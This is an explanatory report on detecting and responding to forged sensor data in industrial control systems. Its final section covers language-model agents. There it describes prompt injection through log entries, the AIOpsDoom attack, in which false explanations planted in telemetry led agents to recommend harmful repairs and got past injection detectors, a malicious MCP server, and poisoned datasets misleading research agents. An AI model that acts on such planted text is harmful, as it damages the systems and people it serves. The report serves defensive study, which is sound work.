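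They prefer the average time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because the same rate can mean different times, depending on how often the software makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 hours if the software decides once a minute, but about every 17 minutes if it decides once a second.

Urbina and colleagues used a room-sized water treatment plant, built for security research, to test how much harm an attacker could do before an alarm. In one stage, a pump adds acid when a sensor reports that the pH is too high. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes and pipes. At first, a simple model of the process with a cumulative test caught every attack the researchers launched. They then assumed an adversary who knew the model, the test and the threshold. Against a more detailed linear model, that adversary could push the pH below 5 in less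 than three minutes without an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but couldn't prevent it. Even these results came at settings that produced a false alarm at least every two minutes, which is too often for operators to accept.

The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the adversary had to make the reported level 0.3 m lower than the actual level to cause an overflow. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, a single-reading test let the tank overflow unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A cumulative test kept the gap under 0.3 m with a false alarm about every 170 minutes, though that interval is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

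The cumulative test also did better on recorded traffic from a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers, and in simulations of a power grid, but most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used single-reading tests. Their measure assumes that the attack leaves some trace in the residual. An adversary who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at its normal level while causing any amount of damage.

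### Plants with hours and relays with milliseconds

Some plants are slow enough that even a cautious detector has plenty of time to raise an alarm. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. When they forged the lowest possible pressure reading, the controller closed a valve to raise the pressure, and the reactor took about 20 hours to become unsafe.

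With so much time available, the researchers could set the limit of their cumulative test very high. The test gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each and still detected attacks within a couple of hours. Smaller deviations from the true pressure took longer to detect. With the limit at half its final value, the alarm came after about 18 minutes when the forged pressure was half the true pressure, and after about 1.8 hours when it was 10% too low.

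They also tested adversaries who knew how the detector worked and wanted to stay hidden for 20 hours. One caused as much error as possible at the start, but the reactor had barely begun to respond when the running total neared its limit. Another added a small constant error. A third, the most effective, began with tiny errors and left the large ones until the end. None made the reactor unsafe at the chosen settings.

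The constant error failed partly because of how the detector made its predictions. In the tank, each prediction starts from the last reported level, so the adversary can add a new error every minute and the errors accumulate. The reactor's detector ran a model alongside the plant and did not correct it with the sensor readings, so each residual contained the whole error in the reported pressure. To stay hidden for *n* readings, the adversary had to keep that error within *h*/*n* + *k*, a limit that falls as the attack lasts longer. This approach works only if the plant stays close to its model. A tank's predicted level drifts without regular correction, as the inlet meter example showed.

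Cárdenas and colleagues also describe the reactor as very resilient and warn that many large control systems are not. It tolerated a frozen pressure reading for 20 hours because it was running steadily when the freeze began. The tank fails in 20 minutes because water is already flowing in faster than it flows out. The time to harm therefore depends on both the plant and when the adversary attacks.

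At the other extreme, the protective relay mentioned earlier, which decides every 4 milliseconds, would make 3,750 to 5,000 decisions before a check that needs 15 to 20 seconds of mains frequency data produced its first result. With ANCHOR-Grid's ten-second window, it would make 2,500. The relay can use only evidence that is available when it has to act. Hatami and colleagues recommend that designers establish the longest tolerable detection delay, the required response time and the time allowed for recovery before they choose any defence.

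### When each forged reading changes the next one

Detection becomes harder when a controller acts on every reading, because its actions change what the sensors measure next. Suppose an adversary subtracts a constant 0.20 m from a tank's reported water level. The controller adds 0.20 m of water, the reported level returns to 2.00 m, and the pump slows. The readings are steady again and the flows balance, but the tank has 0.20 m less room above the water.

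The evidence can disappear even faster than this. If a filter tracks the level and corrects its estimate by half of each residual, the forged offset produces residuals of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025 m. By the fourth minute, the residual is smaller than the usual error because the estimate has moved to match the false reading, much as the car's position estimate did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) discusses this weakness in systems that accumulate their inputs, as a tank accumulates water. In these systems, a constant false offset can stop affecting the residual while it continues to affect the plant. The detector can then catch the attack only in its first moments.

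An adversary can reduce the residuals in those first moments by introducing the offset gradually. If the adversary adds a tenth of the remaining offset each minute, the same 0.20 m produces residuals that average no more than about 0.03 m, the size of the normal error. The CUSUM with *k* = 0.025 would have caught the sudden offset in the first minute, since 0.20 − 0.025 exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.15. When the offset is gradual, the attack's own contribution to *S* never exceeds about 0.02 m.

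Dong and Teixeira propose choosing how strongly the estimator corrects itself so that the hardest-to-detect harmful offset becomes as visible as possible. They measure visibility at a single moment as half the square of the shift in the residual, with the shift in units of the residual's typical error. In the tank, a shift of 0.05 m scores 1.39 and a shift of 0.02 m scores 0.22, which helps explain why slow attacks are so hard to catch.

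The standard Kalman filter is provably the best choice for the moment an attack begins, whichever sensors the adversary controls, but not necessarily one reading later or in the long run. A correction that makes a lasting offset easier to see may make its start harder to detect, so designers have to decide which matters more. For a tank, where the lasting trace can vanish, the first few readings should have priority. The method also uses only one attack pattern at a time, so the designer has to guess how quickly an adversary would introduce the offset.

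Feedback can also limit damage. In Urbina and colleagues' power-grid simulation, an adversary secretly altered the commands to a generator. When the controller responded only to the current error, the grid's frequency stayed well away from its target. Making the controller also respond to the accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of the attack, although the frequency could still swing widely at first. This did not help against forged sensor readings, because the controller was then correcting an error that didn't exist.

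An AI controller that reacts strongly to a forged reading can also shorten the time to harm. If the reported level suddenly falls and the controller doubles the surplus inflow, the tank overflows in 10 minutes instead of 20. Limiting how quickly the controller can change the pump's speed would restore some of that time, regardless of how well the detector performs.

### How benchmark scores hide delay

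Published scores rarely show whether a detector would have caught an attack in time to limit the harm. Most are F1 scores, which reflect missed attacks and false alarms but not detection delay.

Suppose an attack on the tank lasts an hour and the tank overflows after 20 minutes. Two detectors monitor it, and neither raises a false alarm. The first flags minutes 3 to 12 and then stops, perhaps because its estimate has adapted to the forged data. The second flags the last 30 minutes.

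| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attack minutes flagged | 17% | 50% |
| F1, counting each minute | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| F1, counting the whole attack as caught after any alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm before the overflow | Yes | No |

Scoring detectors by counting minutes favours the one that raises the alarm too late. The rule in the third row, known as point adjustment, is common in research on time-series anomalies. It gives both detectors a perfect score, and would do the same for a detector that raised its only alarm in the final minute.

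*Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support* (Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recordings from the same water treatment plant that Urbina and colleagues used. It classed 12 of the 36 attacks as stealthy because the false values stayed within the normal range for at least ten minutes. A combination of CUSUM and a similar test scored an F1 of 61% on these 12, compared with 75% on all 36. The paper's own method, which also looks for disturbed patterns in the last digits of the readings, scored 84% on the stealthy attacks.

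That is a real improvement in accuracy, but the results don't include the time from the first forged reading to the alarm. The reported latency of 187 milliseconds is the time the computer takes to process a window of 512 readings. At one reading a second, those readings take eight and a half minutes to arrive. A detector that updates its window every second might raise an alarm before forged readings fill it, but the published figures don't show how soon. Depending on that delay, the operator of the filling tank could have 19 minutes left when the alarm sounds, or 11.

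At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector flagged 7% of normal data. If that rate applies to separate windows of 512 readings, an operator would get about 12 false alarms a day.

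## What should the system do when its sources disagree?

When an alarm sounds on the filling tank, the controller has to decide what to do with the pump before anyone knows what went wrong. Suppose one level sensor reads 2.40 m, another reads 2.00 m, and the water is rising 0.05 m a minute. The tank will overflow in 12 minutes if the higher reading is right, or in 20 minutes if the lower one is.

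### Why two sensors can't settle it

If one sensor reads 2.40 m and a second reads 2.00 m, the first may be 0.40 m too high or the second 0.40 m too low. The software receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it cannot determine from those numbers alone which sensor is wrong. Their average, 2.20 m, is wrong in both cases.

Other information can shift the odds. If maintenance records show that the second sensor fails three times as often as the first, there is a 75% chance that the second is the faulty one. But those records don't cover attacks, and an adversary who knows that the operator distrusts the second sensor can forge the first sensor's readings.

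The controller may not need to identify which sensor is wrong if there is an action that is safe either way. Here it could reduce the inflow until it matches the outflow, which would hold the level steady whether it is 2.00 or 2.40 m. Some systems have no such action. If a car's lidar shows an obstacle and its camera shows a clear road, driving on risks hitting something, while braking hard risks a collision from behind.

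### Six possible responses

| Response | When it is safe | Timing on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the suspect source | Other evidence shows which source is wrong, and the rest can still measure the level | Immediate once someone has found the cause, which may take hours |
| Hold the last action | The plant will stay safe until someone resolves the disagreement | Immediate, but the tank may overflow after 12 minutes |
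| Limit the actuator | The plant can manage with smaller or slower changes | Immediate, and slowing the rise to 0.01 m a minute allows at least 60 minutes |
| Hand over to a simple controller | That controller can keep the plant safe from its present state, using data it can trust | A minute or two |
| Ask a person | The person has independent information and enough time | 8 minutes if someone has to walk to the pump |
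| Shut down | The plant is safe when stopped | About a minute for the pump to stop |

Whether holding the last action is safe depends on the action. If the inflow matched the outflow, the controller could leave the pump setting unchanged for hours. Holding the last trusted reading is more dangerous, because while a tank is filling, it has the same effect as an attacker freezing the sensor reading.

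Shutting down the pump prevents a flood but may leave customers without water. If they draw 1.5 cubic metres a minute, a tank filled to 2.00 m runs dry in about 13 minutes. Other plants remain dangerous even when stopped. A nuclear reactor, for example, still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown and needs cooling.

### Limiting how far and how fast the actuator moves

A rate limit restricts how quickly an actuator can move, and a total limit restricts how far it can go before an independent check confirms the plant's state. For example, if the controller can add no more than 2 cubic metres to the tank, net of outflow, between independent checks of the level, the water can rise by at most 0.20 m between checks. The total limit works even against a forgery that never triggers an alarm, provided the adversary can't change the count of water added.

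A limit on each command is weaker, because 20 commands that each raise the tank's level by 5 cm still raise it by a metre. CISA and its partner agencies note that error-checking can keep an AI agent's outputs within expected bounds, but each of these 20 commands would pass such a check.

Operators can also tighten the limits in stages as data quality falls. For example, a port that uses software to warn of possible ship collisions could allow only low-level alerts when 25% of the ships' positions are out of date, and hand over to human traffic controllers at 75%. The first stage keeps the software partly useful when only some of the data is late. But this rule checks only the age of each position, so it would miss false positions sent on time, and a forger who can delay messages could trigger both stages.

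### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, and no adversary was involved. The software, called MCAS, activated when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each command was limited in size, but there was no limit on how many times MCAS could repeat it. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, false data from a single angle sensor activated MCAS.

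Each MCAS command moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, by a fixed amount from its current position. Pilots could counter the movement with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the sensor still gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate using only the elevator, the tail surface they control with the column.

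The aircraft had a second angle sensor, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle indicator.

As an interim measure after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive in November 2018 requiring pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. The second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA found that neither crew had been able to manage the stabiliser's movement along with the other effects of the sensor failure in the cockpit. For the redesign, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

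The redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it disables MCAS and the wider speed-trim system for the rest of the flight, according to a document published by the US Senate Commerce Committee. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* gives the threshold as 5.5 degrees. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, it will never push the nose down further than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

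When the two sensors disagree, the new design can switch MCAS off without determining which one is right, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. If both sensors gave similar false readings, the comparison wouldn't detect the problem, but the single activation and the cap on movement would still limit the danger. An operator could likewise switch off an AI model that only reduces a pump's energy use, since little would be lost, but couldn't switch off the only controller that keeps a reactor cool.

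### Handing over to a simple controller

A plant that can't run without a controller needs a backup. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant, while a simpler one that engineers have analysed thoroughly stands by. The engineers work out in advance the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. A switch checks each command from the complex controller and hands control to the simple one if the command could take the plant out of those states before the next check.

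On the tank, an AI model could be the complex controller, and the simple one could just stop the inlet pump. Suppose the water can rise by at most 0.10 m a minute, the level sensor is accurate to within 0.10 m, the switch checks once a minute, and the pump takes a minute to stop. The AI can keep control as long as:

reading + sensor error + fastest rise × (time between checks + time to stop) ≤ 3.00 m

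The highest reading that satisfies this is 2.70 m, because 2.70 + 0.10 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.00. The switch stops the pump above that reading. If those figures are right and the adversary can't tamper with the switch, the tank will not overflow, whatever the AI does.

A frozen reading of 2.00 m defeats this arrangement, because the switch receives the same false level as the AI. Simplex protects against a faulty controller but not against false data. The switch therefore needs data from more than one source and a rule for handling disagreement. To prevent an overflow, it can use the higher of the two level readings. If the true level is 2.40 m and rising 0.05 m a minute, the accurate sensor reads 2.70 m after six minutes, and the switch stops the pump without having to identify the forged sensor.

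This still fails if the adversary freezes both readings, so at least one sensor should connect to the switch without going through the shared gateway. The separate high-level switch at Buncefield was this kind of backup, but it had been left unable to work, and nobody noticed until the tank was overflowing. CISA and its partners warn that adversaries can manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to bypass safety measures. Both the switch and the simple controller should therefore run on equipment that the AI cannot reconfigure.

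Operators also need to time the handover on real equipment. If the pump takes three minutes to stop, switching at 2.70 m is too late, because the water could rise another 0.40 m and there is room for only 0.20 m. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that passes its simulated tests but makes unsafe contact on real hardware, partly because the simulator's clock had no irregular delays. Connecting the real controller to a simulated plant can expose such delays, but Singh and colleagues caution that this test can't establish how equipment will behave in the field without further evidence.

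### Asking a person

For slow processes, the best way to resolve a disagreement may be to ask a person, who can look into the tank, phone a colleague beside it or recall that a technician replaced a sensor that morning. The software should also have a safe default in case nobody replies. For the tank, it could limit the inflow at once, ask the operator to check the level, and stop the pump if no answer arrives within five minutes.

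The person may also receive forged evidence. Hatami and colleagues warn that AI-generated material can persuade a human approver to authorise an unsafe action. An adversary could support a false level of 2.00 m with a fake camera image of the gauge, or imitate a colleague's voice on the phone. The operator should call back on a known number or send someone to look, rather than rely on evidence that arrives with the request.

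Frequent requests wear operators down. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents, and that the distraction can lead to further human error. One of the four principles in their guidance covers oversight and fail-safe design. They advise operators to monitor AI systems, keep them transparent and include them in incident response plans. For the tank, such a plan would specify who can override the AI, how to run the pump by hand and which readings to trust in the meantime.

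### When an adversary can trigger the fallback

Every fallback gives an adversary a new target. If one forged level reading of 2.80 m is enough to stop the pump, an intruder can cause a denial of service, cutting off the water supply whenever they like without having to hide anything or understand the plant.

A loss of trust alone can stop a plant. In May 2021, a ransomware attack hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, even though the attackers had not forged any pressure readings, and began restarting it five days later.

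One option is to require several sensors to agree before a shutdown, but this makes it easier for an adversary to prevent a shutdown that the plant needs.

| Shutdown rule | Sensors an adversary must forge to cause a shutdown | Sensors an adversary must forge to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |

If a shutdown requires signals from *k* of *n* sensors, an adversary must forge *k* sensors to cause one and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent one. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so the operator can raise one only by lowering the other or adding a sensor. Preventing a needed shutdown is probably the greater danger for a tank that could flood a building, but causing a needless one may be just as serious if the tank supplies a hospital. These counts assume that the adversary has to attack each sensor separately.

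A better reply is to make the fallback less damaging, so that the adversary gains less by triggering it. Instead of stopping the pump, the controller could match inflow to outflow, which keeps the water supply running. The inlet meter described earlier reads 1% too high, so the water level would drift by about 12 cm an hour. Even if it drifted upward, it would take five hours to rise from 2.40 to 3.00 m, which would give the operator time to look for the forged sensor, provided the adversary hasn't forged the flow readings as well.

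The response can also be stronger when the evidence is stronger. Hatami and colleagues argue that detection alone isn't a sufficient basis for decisions in safety-critical systems, and that the consequences of false positives limit which defences a plant can use. A single suspicious residual might therefore only slow the pump, while a separate high-level switch could stop it.

Automatic shutdowns can lose a lot of pumping time to false alarms alone. The strictest cumulative test described earlier produced a false alarm about every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. If each one stopped the pump for an hour, the pump would be off for about a month every year. With the setting that gave one false alarm every 14.5 days, it would be off for about 25 hours a year.

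The operator must also decide when the controller can return to normal. If it returns as soon as the readings agree, an attacker can switch the fallback on and off repeatedly and wear out the pump. If only a person can restore normal operation, one forged reading can cause a long interruption. After a disagreement, the redesigned 737 MAX keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight, which has little downside because the aircraft doesn't need it. A water supplier might allow one automatic return at reduced speed and require an inspection after a second disagreement.

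A forced shutdown can also expose an intruder who wanted to stay hidden. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut down the process when a check between their redundant processors failed, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Such exposure can help against an adversary planning secret sabotage, but not against one who only wants to stop the plant.

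### Recovering after the forgery

Blocking the forged readings doesn't remove their effects from the software's estimate. If the estimated level is still 2.00 m when the water is at 2.40 m, the software may reject the first genuine reading as an outlier. The operator has to replace the estimate before returning control to the AI.

To recover, the operator first has to work out when the forgery began, which is always before the alarm. In a cumulative test, the running total returns to zero when there is little sign of a problem, so the last zero before the alarm marks the likely start. A gradual attack may have begun earlier, so the operator should choose a saved estimate from well before that point.

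The software then restores the saved estimate and recalculates everything since, leaving out the suspect readings. For the tank, it subtracts the recorded outflow from the recorded inflow, divides the result by the floor area and adds that to the last trusted level. It should use the amount of water that actually entered the tank, not the amount the controller ordered, because the forged data may have affected the orders too. The recalculation works only if the plant has kept its original readings, preferably in a signed ledger.

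The recalculated level becomes less precise as the saved estimate gets older. The better-tuned test took an average of 34 minutes to catch the slower attack. With the 1% error in the inlet meter, recalculating from an estimate that old puts the level off by about 7 cm. Starting from a day-old estimate puts it off by nearly 3 m, which makes the result useless for this tank. The operator therefore has to keep estimates older than the longest likely detection delay, but recent enough that the errors remain tolerable. An independent measurement, such as a dipstick reading, can then correct the remaining error.

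The operator also has to remove the cause. If the adversary controls the gateway, a corrected estimate will soon be wrong again. The operator may have to reinstall the gateway's software, replace its keys and check every other system that used its data. CISA and its partners note that recovery can take longer when people can't understand how an AI model reaches its decisions, because errors are harder to diagnose. If the model learned from the forged readings, the operator should also restore a version trained before the attack.

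Replacement parts need checking too. The angle sensor on the 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia was a replacement that a workshop had unknowingly miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and investigators couldn't establish that anyone had tested it properly after installation. Before any 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA required its operator to check the accuracy of each angle sensor's readings at known positions. For the tank, an engineer could raise the water to several levels and compare the new sensor's reading with a dipstick at each one, then let the AI run the pump at reduced speed until the readings had agreed for long enough to justify full control.

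## What changes when the decision-maker is a language-model agent?

A conventional controller reads the tank's level as a number. The format check rejects any forged message with words in place of the number, so the adversary can only choose a false value between 0 and 300 cm. A language-model agent also reads text. It is a program that uses a large language model to pick a tool, such as a database query or a restart command, read the result and repeat until the task is finished.

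Suppose an agent supervising the tank reads a forged log entry that gives the level as 2.00 m and adds that the second sensor reads high and should be ignored until someone replaces it. The false number misleads the agent about the water level. If the agent also follows the instruction in the note, it will discard the only sensor giving a true reading. The agent can't ignore all notes, because maintenance staff write genuine ones like this.

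In prompt injection, text that arrives as data works as an instruction to the model. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. An adversary writes an instruction for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives, and puts it in a web page or file name that the assistant will look up. If the assistant downgrades the alert, the adversary has succeeded without breaking into the assistant, its model or an analyst's account.

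The log entry that carries such a sentence may be genuine. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions, notes that whoever requests or stores a file in the cloud chooses its name. The cloud provider correctly records that name, so every program that reads the log receives the adversary's words. The entry is intact, authentic and true, because someone did request a file with that name. The paper proposes separating the fields that the provider generates from those an outsider can write, but its prototype does so at only one step.

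False data can mislead an agent even when it contains no instructions. *HunterAgent* (2026) tests a system that reconstructs an intruder's steps from computer logs after the intruder has deleted some of them. Normally, 90.4% of the system's findings were correct. That share fell to 81.7% when an adversary who knew how the system worked added false records of network connections, equal to 5% of a day's traffic records. The share of wrong findings therefore nearly doubled, while the share of real steps the system found barely changed. Suppressing 10% of one kind of record mainly reduced the share of real steps it found, from 81.5% to 76.9%, and 88.2% of its findings were still correct.

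### What a tool connection leaves out

An agent needs other software to fetch sensor readings. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with written descriptions. The agent's software calls a tool with a structured message, and the server returns the result.

The tank's gateway might average several of the sensor's signed readings, the historian might store the average, and an MCP server might look it up for the agent. The agent may receive only "Tank level: 2.40 m". MCP lets a server include more, but it doesn't require the sensor's signature or the time of measurement, so what the agent receives depends on whoever wrote the server.

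| Missing detail | What the agent can't notice without it |
|---|---|
| Device and route | Two matching levels came through the same gateway |
| Time of measurement | The reading is ten minutes old |
| Counter | The gateway left out some readings |
| Signature | Someone changed the value after the sensor sent it |
| Processing steps | The value is an average or an estimate |

The server or the agent's own software should check the signature on sensor data before passing the data to the model, and attach the result as a label. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which ordinary software does far more reliably than a language model. The label must stay separate from any text an outsider can write, or a forger could fake it by writing "signature verified" in a log entry.

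*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, suggests that such labels should give each piece of evidence a source, a provenance record, a level of trust, a time and a pointer to the original, such as a row number in a database. Signed configuration files would count as authoritative and repair manuals as advisory. Log text that users can influence would be untrusted, so an agent could use it to form a hypothesis but not to justify a change without an independent check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers, because keeping the full text of every tool result would be expensive.

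A label is only as reliable as the server that attaches it. Hatami and colleagues list three main risks with MCP: tool results that mislead the model, servers that nobody has vetted, and credentials that allow more access than a task needs. They cite a 2025 disclosure of a malicious update that made an MCP server secretly copy every email it processed to an attacker. That attack stole data, but a server in the same position could also change a water-level reading before the agent receives it.

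### Operations agents misled by telemetry

The most direct evidence on agents and forged telemetry comes from AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems. AIOps agents investigate faults in an organisation's software and recommend or carry out repairs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that an outsider can exploit these agents. The figures below come from the peer-reviewed version, which is part of the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

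The AIOpsDoom attack requires no account on the target system and no inside knowledge. The adversary causes errors through the application's public interface, and the application records some of the adversary's text with them. In that text, the adversary gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and recommends a harmful repair. The errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent's investigation. An adversary who isn't allowed to change the system can thus get an agent with the necessary permissions to change it.

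The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents managed three test applications, and the adversary tried to induce three kinds of harmful repair. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, meaning that the agent recommended or carried out the adversary's repair.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
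|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable software version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because an outsider could influence only its records of web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the adversary's text. (A chart of the failed runs counts 13 for this application, which would make the success rate 78%, not 82%.)

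When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt injections, none of the attacks succeeded, even in the setting that had been easiest for the adversary. The agent identified the injected text as malicious in 54% of those runs and ignored it in most of the others. The false explanation had offered the agent what looked like a quick way to complete its task, rather than telling it to abandon the task. They report that the false explanation also got past three prompt-injection detectors, including ones from Microsoft and Meta.

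A person who approves each repair might stop the attack, but the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the adversary's explanation. A reviewer who checked that detail would have found it correct. The trials scored only the agents' output, so they don't show how many reviewers would have approved the repairs.

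The 90% figure isn't a reliable estimate for today's products. Both models are well behind those now in use, and GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o. The tests also used research agents and demonstration applications. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of 10%. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) objected that real companies usually convert telemetry to a standard form before using it. The hotel result suggests that this can help, but a correctly formatted log entry can still carry the false explanation.

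### Hiding what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a harmless marker to the application and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. The software then builds a template for each kind of record and marks those fields as untrusted.

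While the agent is running, the software replaces the contents of untrusted fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user caused many errors. Human operators can read the original text.

AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They also report that hiding text typed by users had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. An agent can usually diagnose a fault without that text, but an agent that answers questions about web pages has to read the pages.

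AIOpsShield depends on finding every field an outsider can write to. Defenders have an advantage because they can read the application's source code, but they may still miss a field. Some telemetry also has too little structure for a template. A language model helps write the templates, so Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them. They also acknowledge that AIOpsShield can't stop an adversary who corrupts the agent's tools or other sources of information.

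Hiding text from the agent doesn't make the remaining values true either. If an intruder changes the tank's level from 2.40 to 2.00 m, the false value still reaches the agent because it is in a field that outsiders can't normally write to. An outsider can also cause thousands of real errors. The agent would no longer read the false explanation for them, but it might restart a healthy server to stop them.

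### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

IT systems produce three main kinds of telemetry. Metrics are measurements over time, such as the number of failed requests each minute. Traces follow individual requests from one program to the next. Logs are written records of events. All three often contain evidence of the same fault, so an agent can compare them.

Bilal and colleagues propose a check that first turns each kind of telemetry into comparable features, written φ_m for metrics, φ_t for traces and φ_ℓ for logs. A function *d* then measures how far they disagree. The evidence passes if

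*d*(φ_m, φ_t, φ_ℓ) ≤ δ

The operator uses clean data to set the threshold δ before testing the check against attacks. If evidence fails the check, the agent must look for more confirmation or work with less freedom. In the survey's design, software that the agent can't bypass also allows each change only if the evidence passes this kind of check, the operator's policy permits the change, and the resulting system state meets the safety rules.

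Suppose the feature is the number of failed requests per minute, and *d* is the largest difference between the three counts divided by their average. If the system traces only one request in ten, the software multiplies the trace count by ten. On clean data, *d* exceeds 0.20 in 1% of minutes, so the operator sets δ to 0.20. With one check a minute, this setting would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

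| What happened | Metrics | Traces | Logs | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 100 | 90 | 104 | 0.14 |
| An intruder added 60 false log entries | 100 | 90 | 164 | 0.63 |
| An outsider sent 400 more requests that really failed | 500 | 490 | 504 | 0.03 |

The check catches the false log entries in the second row but misses the attack in the third, where the adversary caused the errors and all three sources recorded them correctly. An attack like AIOpsDoom could therefore pass a check on error counts, because only the explanation in the text is false. Hiding outsiders' text would remove that explanation but wouldn't expose the 60 false entries, so an operator who faces both kinds of attack needs both defences.

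Bilal and colleagues warn that the check doesn't establish truth, because correlated sources can agree and still be wrong. If one program on a server produces its metrics, traces and logs, an intruder who controls that program can falsify all three in the same way. Their survey presents its equations as templates for designers and doesn't test this check, so it gives no detection rate to weigh against the false alarms.

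Operators can also compare the same data at two points on its route. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a coding agent that recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked. An adversary falsely reports failures of secure libraries and successes for a malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the reports that users' programs sent with those that the analysis software received. This would expose changes made in transit, but not false reports sent by a user. The operator should therefore check whether one source accounts for most of the reported failures, for example 90%, although an adversary with many accounts could avoid that check.

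### Asking the agent to audit its data

An operator could also tell the agent to be suspicious. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this on research data, which an agent can study for longer than a live reading. They gave three AI agents research questions on five topics, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety. For each topic, they had altered a genuine dataset and added a misleading description. They kept the altered copies in private storage that looked public to the agents, so no false data reached other researchers.

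The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a defence, they retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.6% of all runs, the final report included the false finding with no warning. The rate was 62% for Gemini, 55% for Claude and 31% for Codex. The agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs.

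Retrieving the genuine dataset as well as the altered one didn't always help. Some agents that found both criticised the methods behind the genuine one. Some also gave the altered data credentials that its description never claimed, such as coming from a preregistered study. Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis made the attack less successful but didn't help agents recognise altered data. They mainly changed which datasets the agents retrieved.

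The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs, a third of which had no defence. The first defence instructed the agent to act as an honest, critical and statistically careful scientist. The second added an audit in which the agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked signs of its reputation, searched for statistical anomalies, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone had poisoned it.

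| Result | Scientist instructions | Instructions plus audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered dataset | 81% | 40% |
| Agent flagged the manipulation | 31% | 77% |
| Report gave the false finding without a warning | 17% | 0% |

The general instructions helped, but the audit helped much more. The two best predictors of whether an agent would rate the altered data as high-risk were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, such as impossible values or numbers spread too evenly. An agent looking after the tank could similarly compare the level with the flow readings and look for a value that never varies.

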